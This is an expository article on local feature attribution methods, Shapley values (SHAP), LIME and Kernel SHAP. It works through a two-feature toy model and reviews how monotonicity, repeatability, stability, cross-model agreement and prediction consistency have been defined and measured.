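# Consistency and faithfulness of local feature attributions: Shapley values, LIME and related methods

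## What do Shapley values and local surrogates compute?

Local feature attribution explains individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A model is a function $f$ that takes a list of measured properties (its features) and returns a number, such as a price or the probability that a patient has a certain illness. The feature values of one case make up an input $x$, and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for that case. An attribution, or contribution, is the number that an explanation gives to one feature for one prediction. It is positive if the feature's value raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The same feature may get a different number, even one of the opposite sign, for another input.

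The two best-known families of local attribution methods are Shapley-value methods and local surrogates. Shapley-value methods, which most people know as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divide a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Local surrogates are simple models, usually linear, that approximate a complex model around one input. The standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In their basic form, both are model-agnostic, which means they only require feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

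People want such explanations because they have to act on single predictions or are affected by them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows medicine but not the model can judge whether those reasons make sense. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank turned them down and what would have to change.

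Explanations can also expose faults that don't show up in a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. All of these uses assume that the attributions reflect what the model does.

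This is easier to check on a toy model that we can understand without an explanation method. The model has two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its output is $f = 4x_1x_2$, which is 4 when both features are 1 and 0 in the other three cases, so the mean output is 1. Neither feature has any effect unless the other is 1. Part of the output is therefore an interaction that no sum of single-feature functions can express, but an attribution method still has to turn it into one number per feature.

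### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing the proceeds of a game in which players form coalitions. Suppose a function $v$ gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$. When player $j$ joins $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, and the size of this change usually depends on who is in the coalition already. Shapley's solution was to average over the possibilities. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as players and the prediction as the proceeds. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko first proposed this in 2010, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, and it became widely known when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. With $M$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

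$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $j$, including the empty set. The bracket is the change that $j$ brings when we already know the features in $S$, and the fraction is the weight on that change. If we learn the features one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that we know exactly the features in $S$ just before we learn $j$, because $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of the $M!$ possible orders put the features in $S$ before $j$ and the rest after it. Chen and colleagues write the Shapley value directly as an average over all orders. With two features, the two weights are 1/2 each. With three, they are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

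The formula leaves the choice of $v$ open, and this is where a model differs from a game. A trained model normally takes all of its features at once, so the prediction from only some of them has no ready-made meaning. The usual solution is to fill in the unknown features with values from the data and average the outputs. The rule for doing so is the value function, and there are two common ones. The interventional value function is

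$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the known features, held at the values of the explained input, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones, drawn at random from the data without regard to the known values. The observational value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

which averages only over cases that share the known values. Many papers call the first "marginal" and the second "conditional". The word "interventional" comes from causal inference: as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue, setting an input to the model by hand breaks its statistical ties to the other inputs, and the first formula is the expected output after such an intervention.

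Janzing and colleagues give a simple example in which the interventional and observational functions produce different Shapley values. The model is $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and the two binary features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. At the input (1,1) the output is 1 and the mean output is 1/2. Under the interventional function, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the observational function, each feature gets 1/4, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. Researchers disagree about which of these an explanation should report.

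Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the observational function, but to make the computation manageable they treated the features as independent, which amounts to using the interventional function. Jullum and colleagues find that almost all current software packages still compute only interventional values. The choice makes no difference for the toy model, because its features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two functions agree only when the features are mutually independent.

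Whichever function one uses, the attributions and a fixed base value add up exactly to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\emptyset) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It is known as efficiency in game theory and as completeness in some of the explanation literature. It holds because, for any order in which the features become known, the value starts at $v(\emptyset)$, the mean output, and ends at $f(x)$, so the changes along the way sum to the difference between the two. The average over orders therefore has the same sum.

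SHAP values therefore divide up the prediction's deviation from the average prediction, not the prediction itself (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). In a linear model, a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ and mean $\mu_j$ has an interventional SHAP value of $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$. A feature at its mean gets zero, however large its coefficient, so a zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

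Local accuracy alone permits any division that adds up. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. Missingness requires that a feature missing from the input receive zero attribution. The other property restricts how attributions can change when the model changes. Lundberg and Lee call it consistency, but the game theory term, monotonicity, distinguishes it from other kinds of consistency.

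For the toy model at the input (1,1), the expected output is 1 when neither feature is known. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, $x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the expected output is 2. By symmetry, it is also 2 if only $x_2 = 1$ is known. When both are known, the output is 4. Feature $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.5. Feature $x_2$ also gets 1.5, and the initial expected output plus the two SHAP values equals the model's output, 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.

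At (1,0) the two features get different attributions. Knowing $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 1 to 2, as before, but knowing $x_2 = 0$ makes the output 0. Feature $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. Feature $x_2$ changes the expected output by −1 if it comes first and by −2 if it comes second, which averages to −1.5. The initial expected output plus the two attributions again equals the actual output: 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

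The number of coalitions to evaluate grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, and each coalition requires averaging over many runs of the model. Most of the technical work on SHAP has therefore gone into approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the sum.

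### LIME

LIME starts from a different idea. A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and yet behave simply enough near one input for a linear model to imitate it there. Ribeiro and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Describe the input by simplified features that are either on or off. For a text these can be the words, present or absent. For an image they can be patches, shown or greyed out. The explained input has all of them on.
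2. Make perturbed samples by switching some of these features off at random. Translate each sample back into a form that the model accepts, and record the model's output for it.
3. Give each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance from the explained input. The original paper uses $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weights fall off.
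4. Fit a linear model $g(z') = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z'_j$ to the recorded outputs, where $z'_j$ is 1 if simplified feature $j$ is on and 0 if it is off.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on complexity,

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

In the original version, the penalty is a cap on the number of features the surrogate may use. The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the attributions.

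For tables of numbers, the meaning of "off" depends on the implementation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default code, which divides the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a sample, the code picks a bin for each feature, uniformly and independently of the other features, and then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The simplified feature is on if the sampled value falls into the same bin as the explained input's value, and off otherwise. The code also applies a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero, but with the default 5,000 samples the penalty is so light that the result is practically the same without it.

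This version measures distance by counting the features whose bins differ from those of the explained input. A sample that differs in $m$ features gets weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features. A value just across a bin boundary is therefore treated as being as far away as one at the other end of the feature's range. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues make the same objection in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, where they note that the weight grows with the number of features kept, which does not ensure that samples nearer to the input weigh more.

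The default weights are also rather flat. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the samples of tabular LIME resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the distance weights are meant to counterbalance this. But a sample that shares no bin with the explained input ($m = d$) still gets a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, about half that of a sample from the same bins, whatever the number of features. Narrowing the kernel may not fix this. If it is too narrow, only samples with every simplified feature on keep any weight, and then, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out, the linear fit collapses to a constant.

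In the toy model each feature has just two values, so each value can serve as its own bin and the samples fall evenly on the four possible inputs. Take equal weights and no penalty. This simplifies LIME, though given how flat the default weights are it does not distort it much. The least-squares slope for $x_1$ is then the mean output where $x_1 = 1$, which is 2, minus the mean output where $x_1 = 0$, which is 0. The slope for $x_2$ is also 2. The fitted plane has to pass through the mean output of 1 at the mean input (1/2, 1/2), which makes the intercept −1. The surrogate is

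$$g = -1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2.$$

The general result of Garreau and von Luxburg for very wide kernels gives the same coefficients when there are two bins per feature.

With equal weights, the fit does not depend on which input is being explained, so the surrogate is the same at all four inputs. Only the reported coefficients differ. LIME reports the effect of a feature being "on", and at (1,0) $x_2$ is "on" when it equals 0, so the reported coefficients are 2 and −2 instead of 2 and 2. At (1,1) the surrogate predicts 3, while the model outputs 4. Weights of the default width would reduce this gap but not close it, raising the coefficients at (1,1) to about 2.33 and the surrogate's prediction to about 3.30.

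### Kernel SHAP

An average over orders of arrival and a regression on perturbed samples do not look like the same kind of object. Lundberg and Lee's observation was that the resulting explanations have the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is on. One can then ask whether some choice of weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. There is such a choice. Drop the penalty, let the quantity to be fitted for each set $S$ of "on" features be $v(S)$, and weight the squared errors by

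$$k(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper that economists had known an equivalent result since the 1980s. The method is called Kernel SHAP.

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set because the denominator is zero. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, treat these infinite weights as two constraints on the regression. The constant must equal $v(\emptyset)$, and the constant plus all the attributions must equal $v$ of the full set, which is the prediction. The fit must therefore satisfy local accuracy exactly, even if this makes it less accurate on other subsets.

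For all other sets, the weight depends only on the size of the set and is largest for sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a set containing one feature has weight 0.1 and a set of five has weight 0.0014, about 70 times less. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features are turned off. A rough intuition for the Shapley kernel is that a nearly empty set shows what a feature does almost alone, and a nearly full set shows what it adds to almost everything else. In medium-sized sets, the effects of many features are mixed together.

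For the toy model at (1,1) the regression is small enough to do by hand. The constraints are $\phi_0 = 1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 3$. The two sets in the middle, $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, both have worth 2 and weight 1/2, so the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac12(1 + \phi_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac12(1 + \phi_2 - 2)^2.$$

The solution is 1.5 for each feature, as before. The fit is not perfect even here, since with only $x_1$ on, the explanation gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while the expected output is 2. At (1,0) the constraint becomes $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = -1$, the single-feature coalitions have worths 2 and 0, and the same calculation gives 0.5 and −1.5.

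With more features, Kernel SHAP cannot evaluate every set either, so it samples sets, much as LIME samples perturbed inputs. Covert and Lee proved that the estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that the estimates are unbiased for a finite sample. But when they repeated the estimation 250 times for one prediction from a census income dataset, nearly all the error was random variation rather than bias.

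Lundberg and Lee also concluded that LIME must violate local accuracy, what they call consistency (monotonicity), or both, because its weights are chosen heuristically and do not yield Shapley values. In the toy example, LIME violates local accuracy by giving 3 instead of 4.

LIME and Kernel SHAP differ in the values they fit as well as in their weights. When LIME switches $x_2$ off at (1,1), it runs the model with $x_2 = 0$ and records an output of 0. When SHAP treats $x_2$ as unknown, it averages the output over both values of $x_2$ and gets 2. For the sets "none, $x_1$ only, $x_2$ only, both", in that order, LIME fits its plane to 0, 0, 0 and 4, whereas Kernel SHAP fits to 1, 2, 2 and 4. Giving LIME the Shapley kernel would therefore not be enough to make the two explanations match.

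### The two explanations side by side

| Input | Model output | SHAP values of x1, x2 | Base value 1 plus SHAP values | LIME coefficients as displayed | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 4 | 1.5, 1.5 | 4 | 2, 2 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −1.5, 0.5 | 0 | −2, 2 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −2, −2 | −1 |

The pattern in these numbers becomes clear if one rewrites the model as

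$$4x_1x_2 = 1 + (2x_1 - 1) + (2x_2 - 1) + (2x_1 - 1)(2x_2 - 1).$$

The first term is the mean output. The next two are the separate effects of the two features, each of which averages to zero over the data. The last term is the interaction, which equals +1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ. The LIME surrogate consists of only the first three terms, so it misses the model's output by exactly 1 at every input. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features. Feature $x_1$ therefore gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 at (1,1) and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at (1,0), where the 1 is its separate effect.

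The difference between LIME's 2 and SHAP's 1.5 means little, because the two methods measure different changes. LIME's coefficient is the change in the surrogate when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. The SHAP value compares $x_1 = 1$ with not knowing $x_1$, which is a smaller step. The two methods would give different numbers even for a model without interactions, and neither would be wrong.

Other features of the example are harder to dismiss, and they raise three questions. The first is whether the explanations agree with each other. The value $x_1 = 1$ gets 1.5 at one input and 0.5 at another, though the model is the same. It is not obvious whether this is a defect or a correct report of an interaction. The second is whether an explanation matches the model. The surrogate is off by 1 at the input it is supposed to explain. SHAP's total is exact there, but the construction guarantees this, so it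 is not evidence of a match anywhere else. The third is whether an explanation carries over to other inputs. Adding the 0.5 that $x_1 = 1$ gets at (1,0) and the 0.5 that $x_2 = 1$ gets at (0,1) to the base value of 1 gives 2, but the model's output at (1,1) is 4.

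## What does it mean for explanations to be consistent?

Researchers use "consistency" for several properties, so whether it is inconsistent for $x_1 = 1$ to get different SHAP values at (1,1) and (1,0) depends on the definition. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found that even basic terms such as "interpretability" have no settled use. They list "continuity" and "consistency" as separate criteria, while other reviews that they compare use the terms stability, robustness, reliability or fragility. Looking at what a test holds fixed and what it compares makes the properties easier to tell apart.

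| Property | Held fixed | Compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Input and method | One feature's attribution in two models | It does not fall if the feature contributes more |
| Identical results on repeated runs | Model, input and method | Explanations from several runs | They are the same |
| Stability | Model and method | Explanations of similar inputs | They are similar |
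| Prediction consistency | Model, method and explanation | Predictions for inputs that share the explanation | They are the same |
| Agreement across models | Input, method and prediction | Explanations of different models | They are similar |
| Recombination test | Model and method | A sum of contributions from several explanations, and the model's output on a new input | They match |

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Exact SHAP values satisfy monotonicity and are the same on every run, but the attribution of $x_1 = 1$ drops by 1 between two inputs that differ only in $x_2$.

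### Monotonicity

Monotonicity, Lundberg and Lee's "consistency", requires that a feature's attribution not fall if someone changes the model so that the feature contributes more. To make "contributes more" exact, let $v$ and $v'$ be the value functions of the old and the new model at the same input. If

$$v'(S \cup \{j\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$$

for every set $S$ that leaves out feature $j$, then monotonicity requires $\phi'_j \ge \phi_j$. Shapley values satisfy this because $\phi_j$ is a weighted average of exactly these differences, and the weights are positive and do not depend on the model. If no difference gets smaller, the average can't either.

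Some widely used methods violated consistency. Lundberg and Lee (2017) constructed an example with two decision trees in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, and Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) developed it further in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and outputs a number that depends on the results. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

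An older method, named after Ando Saabas, follows the patient down the tree. Each answer changes the average output of the cases that are still possible, and the method attributes this change to the feature in the question. For a patient with both symptoms, the two methods give:

| | Mean output | Patient's output | SHAP: fever, cough | Saabas: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |
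| Model B | 25 | 90 | 30, 35 | 40, 25 |

Model A splits on fever first. The fever value raises the average prediction from 20 to 40, and the cough value then raises it to 80. Model B splits on cough first, so the cough value raises the average from 25 to 50, and the fever value then raises it to 90. Cough contributes 5 more in Model B whether we learn of it first (25 instead of 20) or second (45 instead of 40), so its SHAP value is 5 higher there. But its Saabas attribution falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B.

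The Saabas method fails because it uses a single order of features, which changes with the tree. Gain, a common measure of importance over a whole dataset, has the same fault. It totals the reduction in squared error from all the questions about a feature, and for cough it falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that such numbers cannot be used to reliably compare even features of the same model. In Model B, both the Saabas method and gain rank fever above cough, although cough contributes more.

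Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given value function, only Shapley values satisfy monotonicity, local accuracy and missingness. Interventional and observational SHAP values use different value functions, and each is the unique solution for its own, so the theorem does not help in choosing between them.

The three properties uniquely determine the Shapley values only when combined with a fourth, symmetry, which requires that two features that contribute the same to every set get the same attribution. For example, a rule that always introduces fever before cough, whatever the tree looks like, gives fever 20 and cough 40 in Model A, and fever 20 and cough 45 in Model B. These attributions add up to the right totals and satisfy monotonicity, but they are not Shapley values.

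Symmetry seems to match what people expect. Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in the patient's risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. The participants did not see Model B, so the study did not test whether people also expect monotonicity.

Monotonicity is the best established of the properties in this section because anyone can check the theorem and the tree example by hand. But it only compares two models at the same input. For example, if we replace $4x_1x_2$ by $5x_1x_2$, monotonicity implies that the attributions at (1,1) must not fall, and they rise from 1.5 to 1.875. It doesn't constrain how the attributions at (1,1) relate to those at (1,0).

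### Repeated runs

Asking twice for an explanation of the same prediction should give the same answer. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, made this the first of three axioms:

- Identity: identical inputs get identical explanations.
- Separability: different inputs get different explanations.
- Stability: similar inputs get similar explanations.

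Honegger tested LIME and SHAP on two datasets, one of house prices around Seattle and one of machine failures. The models were XGBoost tree ensembles for both datasets and a small neural network for the machine data. In all three experiments, LIME satisfied identity in 0% of cases and SHAP in 100%.

The 0% exaggerates LIME's inconsistency. LIME draws random samples, so its coefficients nearly always differ a little between runs, and the test counts a difference in the fifth decimal place the same as a reversal of the ranking. Fixing the random seed would raise the score to 100%, though Honegger regards needing a fixed seed as a violation in itself.

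The toy model gives an idea of the actual size of the noise. With equal weights and $n$ samples, LIME's coefficient for $x_1$ varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.2 for 100 samples and 0.03 for the default 5,000. All of this noise comes from the interaction. If the model were additive, the linear surrogate would fit every sample perfectly and the coefficients would be the same on every run. Large variation between LIME runs can therefore be a symptom of poor fit, and drawing more samples removes the variation without improving the fit. (With numerical features there is a further source of noise, because the model's output can vary within a bin.)

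SHAP's 100% needs a similar qualification. Honegger explained the tree ensembles with Tree SHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues that computes SHAP values for trees exactly, without random sampling. The neural network required Kernel SHAP, which took over five minutes per explanation, so Honegger explained only 5,456 cases. Kernel SHAP normally samples sets of features, so its estimates repeat exactly only if it uses the same random numbers.

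SHAP's results are perfectly repeatable when they are computed exactly, but not when SHAP has to sample. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran Tree SHAP ten times on the same input and found no variance, while Kernel SHAP had a variance of 0.007. Covert and Lee's repeated estimates also differed from run to run.

### Nearby inputs

Most people would expect two nearly identical houses to get nearly identical explanations. Honegger tested this on 5,355 houses. For each house, he ranked the others by how similar they were to it, then by how similar their explanations were to its explanation, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP. The lowest for any house was slightly negative for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP.

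The comparison favours SHAP for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its explanations. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value changes linearly with the feature's value, so distances between explanations follow distances between inputs almost automatically. LIME's coefficients for the same model change only when a value crosses into another bin, apart from sampling noise. This is sensible, since a feature has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, but staying constant does not improve an explanation's score on Honegger's test.

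Separability produced larger differences. On the machine data with the tree ensemble, 22,163 of LIME's 218,115 explanations were duplicates, against 312 of SHAP's. With the neural network and its smaller sample, neither method produced any. LIME's duplicates are puzzling, because its explanation of the same machine changed every time, so its explanations of different machines should rarely match. Duplicates are also not always a fault, since two inputs that differ only in a feature the model ignores should get the same explanation. Honegger therefore has to assume that the model uses every feature.

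Some tests compare the explanations of inputs in the same class, rather than those of similar inputs. For the machine data, Honegger sorted the explanations into clusters and checked whether machines with the same predicted failure landed in the same cluster. LIME had fewer violations than SHAP with the tree ensemble (164 against 316) but more with the neural network (26 against 2). *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that classify the sentiment of a text. Its score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of inputs with the same label. The score is 1 if the attributions always point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated on average.

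However, inputs can belong to the same class for different reasons. Suppose the toy model assigns the label "yes" when its output is above 2. Then (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) all get "no", the first because of $x_2$, the second because of $x_1$ and the third because of both. Their SHAP values are (0.5, −1.5), (−1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the average cosine similarity is about 0.1. So exact explanations of a very simple model score close to the level that Sakib and colleagues interpret as unstable reasoning.

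A more careful test takes into account how far apart the inputs are. It computes the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

for inputs $x'$ in a small neighbourhood of $x$ and looks for the largest value. Mathematicians call an upper bound on this ratio a Lipschitz constant. A small constant means that no small change in the input moves the explanation far.

Local accuracy limits how small the ratio should be. When the output changes, the attributions must change by the same amount in total, so with $M$ features at least one attribution must change by at least $1/M$ of that amount. Between (1,1) and (1,0), the toy model's output falls by 4 and the attributions change by −1 and −3, which makes the ratio about 3.2. An explanation that hardly changed here would fail to reflect the drop in the model's output.

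If a model is smooth, its SHAP values are reasonably stable, at least in the interventional version. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Each $v(S)$ is an average of model outputs with the unknown features filled in the same way for both inputs, so it changes by at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert$. An attribution is an average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most $2L\lVert x - x' \rVert$.

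This guarantee does not cover every case. Observational values also depend on which cases in the data match the known features, and this set can change abruptly even if the model is smooth. Tree ensembles jump at their thresholds, so no finite $L$ holds for them. Two almost identical houses on either side of a threshold can get quite different SHAP values, and those values may describe the model correctly. We therefore cannot tell from a bad stability score alone whether the instability comes from the explanation or the model.

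### Four reliability axioms

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas. They require a reliable explanation to change little when the input has small noise, when two features become redundant, when the model changes slightly during training, and when the data shift between sources or over time. They call the average distance between the explanations before and after such a change the drift $\Delta$, and convert it into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$. They judge that LIME fails the requirement on input noise, because of its sampling noise, and that SHAP fails those on redundancy and distribution shift.

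The redundancy axiom requires a property that SHAP was never designed to have. For example, suppose the model $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ has two binary features that are always equal, with each value equally common. At (1,1), both features have a SHAP value of 1/4. If we merge them into a single feature, its SHAP value is 1/2. SHAP fails the test because the test deletes one copy's attribution and compares the remaining 1/4 with the merged feature's 1/2. If the test added the two attributions together instead, SHAP would pass in this example. Splitting an important feature into copies is still a problem for a user who looks only at the ranking of features, because it can push each copy down the list. But this happens because the features share credit, not because of random noise.

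The experiments are hard to interpret. Sengupta and colleagues computed drift for neural networks on three datasets, using an approximate version of SHAP. Under small input noise, SHAP's drift was 0.95 for brain recordings, 0.76 for motion-sensor data and 0.98 for Norwegian electricity demand, and it was almost the same under redundancy. The same table lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP on the motion data, which should be impossible for an average of distances. In that table, randomly generated explanations also have less drift over time than SHAP on all three datasets. For the brain recordings, the text describes SHAP as less smooth over time than integrated gradients, a method based on derivatives, but SHAP's drift in the table is about half that of integrated gradients.

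A good score also means little on its own. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect score but is useless. The method that does best in their comparison has zero drift by construction. The weakness of Shapley values when features are redundant is still well supported, because earlier studies reported it and small examples like the one above confirm it. The drift figures need to be recalculated independently before anyone relies on them.

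### Agreement across models

Several models can be about equally accurate on the same data and give the same answer for most cases. If their explanations differ, the reasons a person receives depend on which model the institution happened to choose. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression, a linear model for classification, on 24 datasets with three random seeds each. The comparison covered only test inputs that all five models gave the same label, on average 68% of them. Each input allowed ten pairs of models to be compared, for a total of 93,510 comparisons of SHAP values.

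In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values was below 0.5. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs also differed in at least one of the top three features. In a dataset about the risk of reoffending, for defendants whom both models classed as high-risk, prior convictions ranked first for XGBoost and age ranked first for the logistic regression.

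Thackshanaramana calls such models "prediction-equivalent", but they agree only on labels, and quite different functions can give the same labels. For example, if outputs above 2 count as "yes", the toy model and its linear surrogate $g = -1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$ give the same label at all four inputs. At (1,0), however, the SHAP values are 0.5 and −1.5 for the toy model, but 1 and −1 for the surrogate. Both explanations are exact. They differ because only the toy model contains an interaction, and identical explanations would be wrong about at least one of the models. The paper also offers a proof that the gap between tree ensembles and linear models persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains interactions. The toy example makes this plausible.

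It is less certain how much of the measured gap comes from the type of model. Thackshanaramana used Tree SHAP for the tree ensembles and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so every tree–linear pair differed in the algorithm as well as in the model. The two algorithms may also use different value functions, because Tree SHAP as Lundberg and colleagues first published it approximates the observational one, whereas Kernel SHAP normally uses the interventional one. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which treats all models alike, the mean correlations were 0.658 and 0.580, and the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME's linear approximation smooths out the differences between models, but the switch to a single algorithm could also have contributed.

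A further experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, with no spread, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost uses all the data for every tree by default, so changing the seed normally has no effect, and the perfect correlation probably comes from comparing a model with itself. Neural networks, where the seed does matter, had a mean correlation of 0.552 with each other, barely higher than the 0.525 between linear models and tree ensembles in the same experiment.

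According to Thackshanaramana's literature review, other groups had already found that retraining a neural network changes its SHAP values, and that models of similar accuracy can have conflicting attributions. These results support the study's general finding, but the 35.4% figure comes from this study alone and would change with the mix of models.

If the outputs of two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input that the value function uses, then each $v(S)$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ and each SHAP value by at most $2\varepsilon$. Matching labels do not guarantee such a bound. Even identical outputs on all of the data do not guarantee similar interventional values, because the value function also runs the models on combinations of features that never occur. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that are always equal, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ agree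 on every case in the data, but at (1,1) their interventional SHAP values are (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). The observational values are the same for both models, because they depend only on cases that can occur, but they also give credit to the feature that each model ignores.

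## Do inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction?

Prediction consistency reverses the stability test by comparing the predictions of inputs that share an explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed it as a measure of faithfulness for classifiers, models that output a label instead of a number. In their view, an explanation should ideally be enough to determine the label. If a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", then it should give the same label to every other photograph with that explanation.

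### Consistency and sufficiency

Let $f(x)$ be the label of input $x$, let $e(x)$ be its explanation, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs that the model meets in practice. The local consistency at $x$ is the probability that another input with the same explanation has the same label:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr).$$

Global consistency, $m^c$, is the average of $m^c(x)$ over inputs drawn from $\mu$.

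Suppose the toy model again gives the label "yes" when its output is above 2. Its four inputs all have different SHAP values, so no two inputs with different labels share an explanation, and consistency is 1. If the explanation is instead the equation of the LIME surrogate, $-1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$, all four inputs share it. Only (1,1) gets "yes", so local consistency is 1/4 there and 3/4 at the other three inputs. Global consistency is 1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 0.625.

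This number, $m^c$, is also the accuracy of a decoder who sees only the explanation and guesses the label at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs with that explanation. A decoder who always picks the most common label for each explanation does at least as well, but Dasgupta and colleagues show that this can at most halve the error. In the surrogate example, random guessing is wrong 37.5% of the time and always guessing "no" is wrong 25% of the time.

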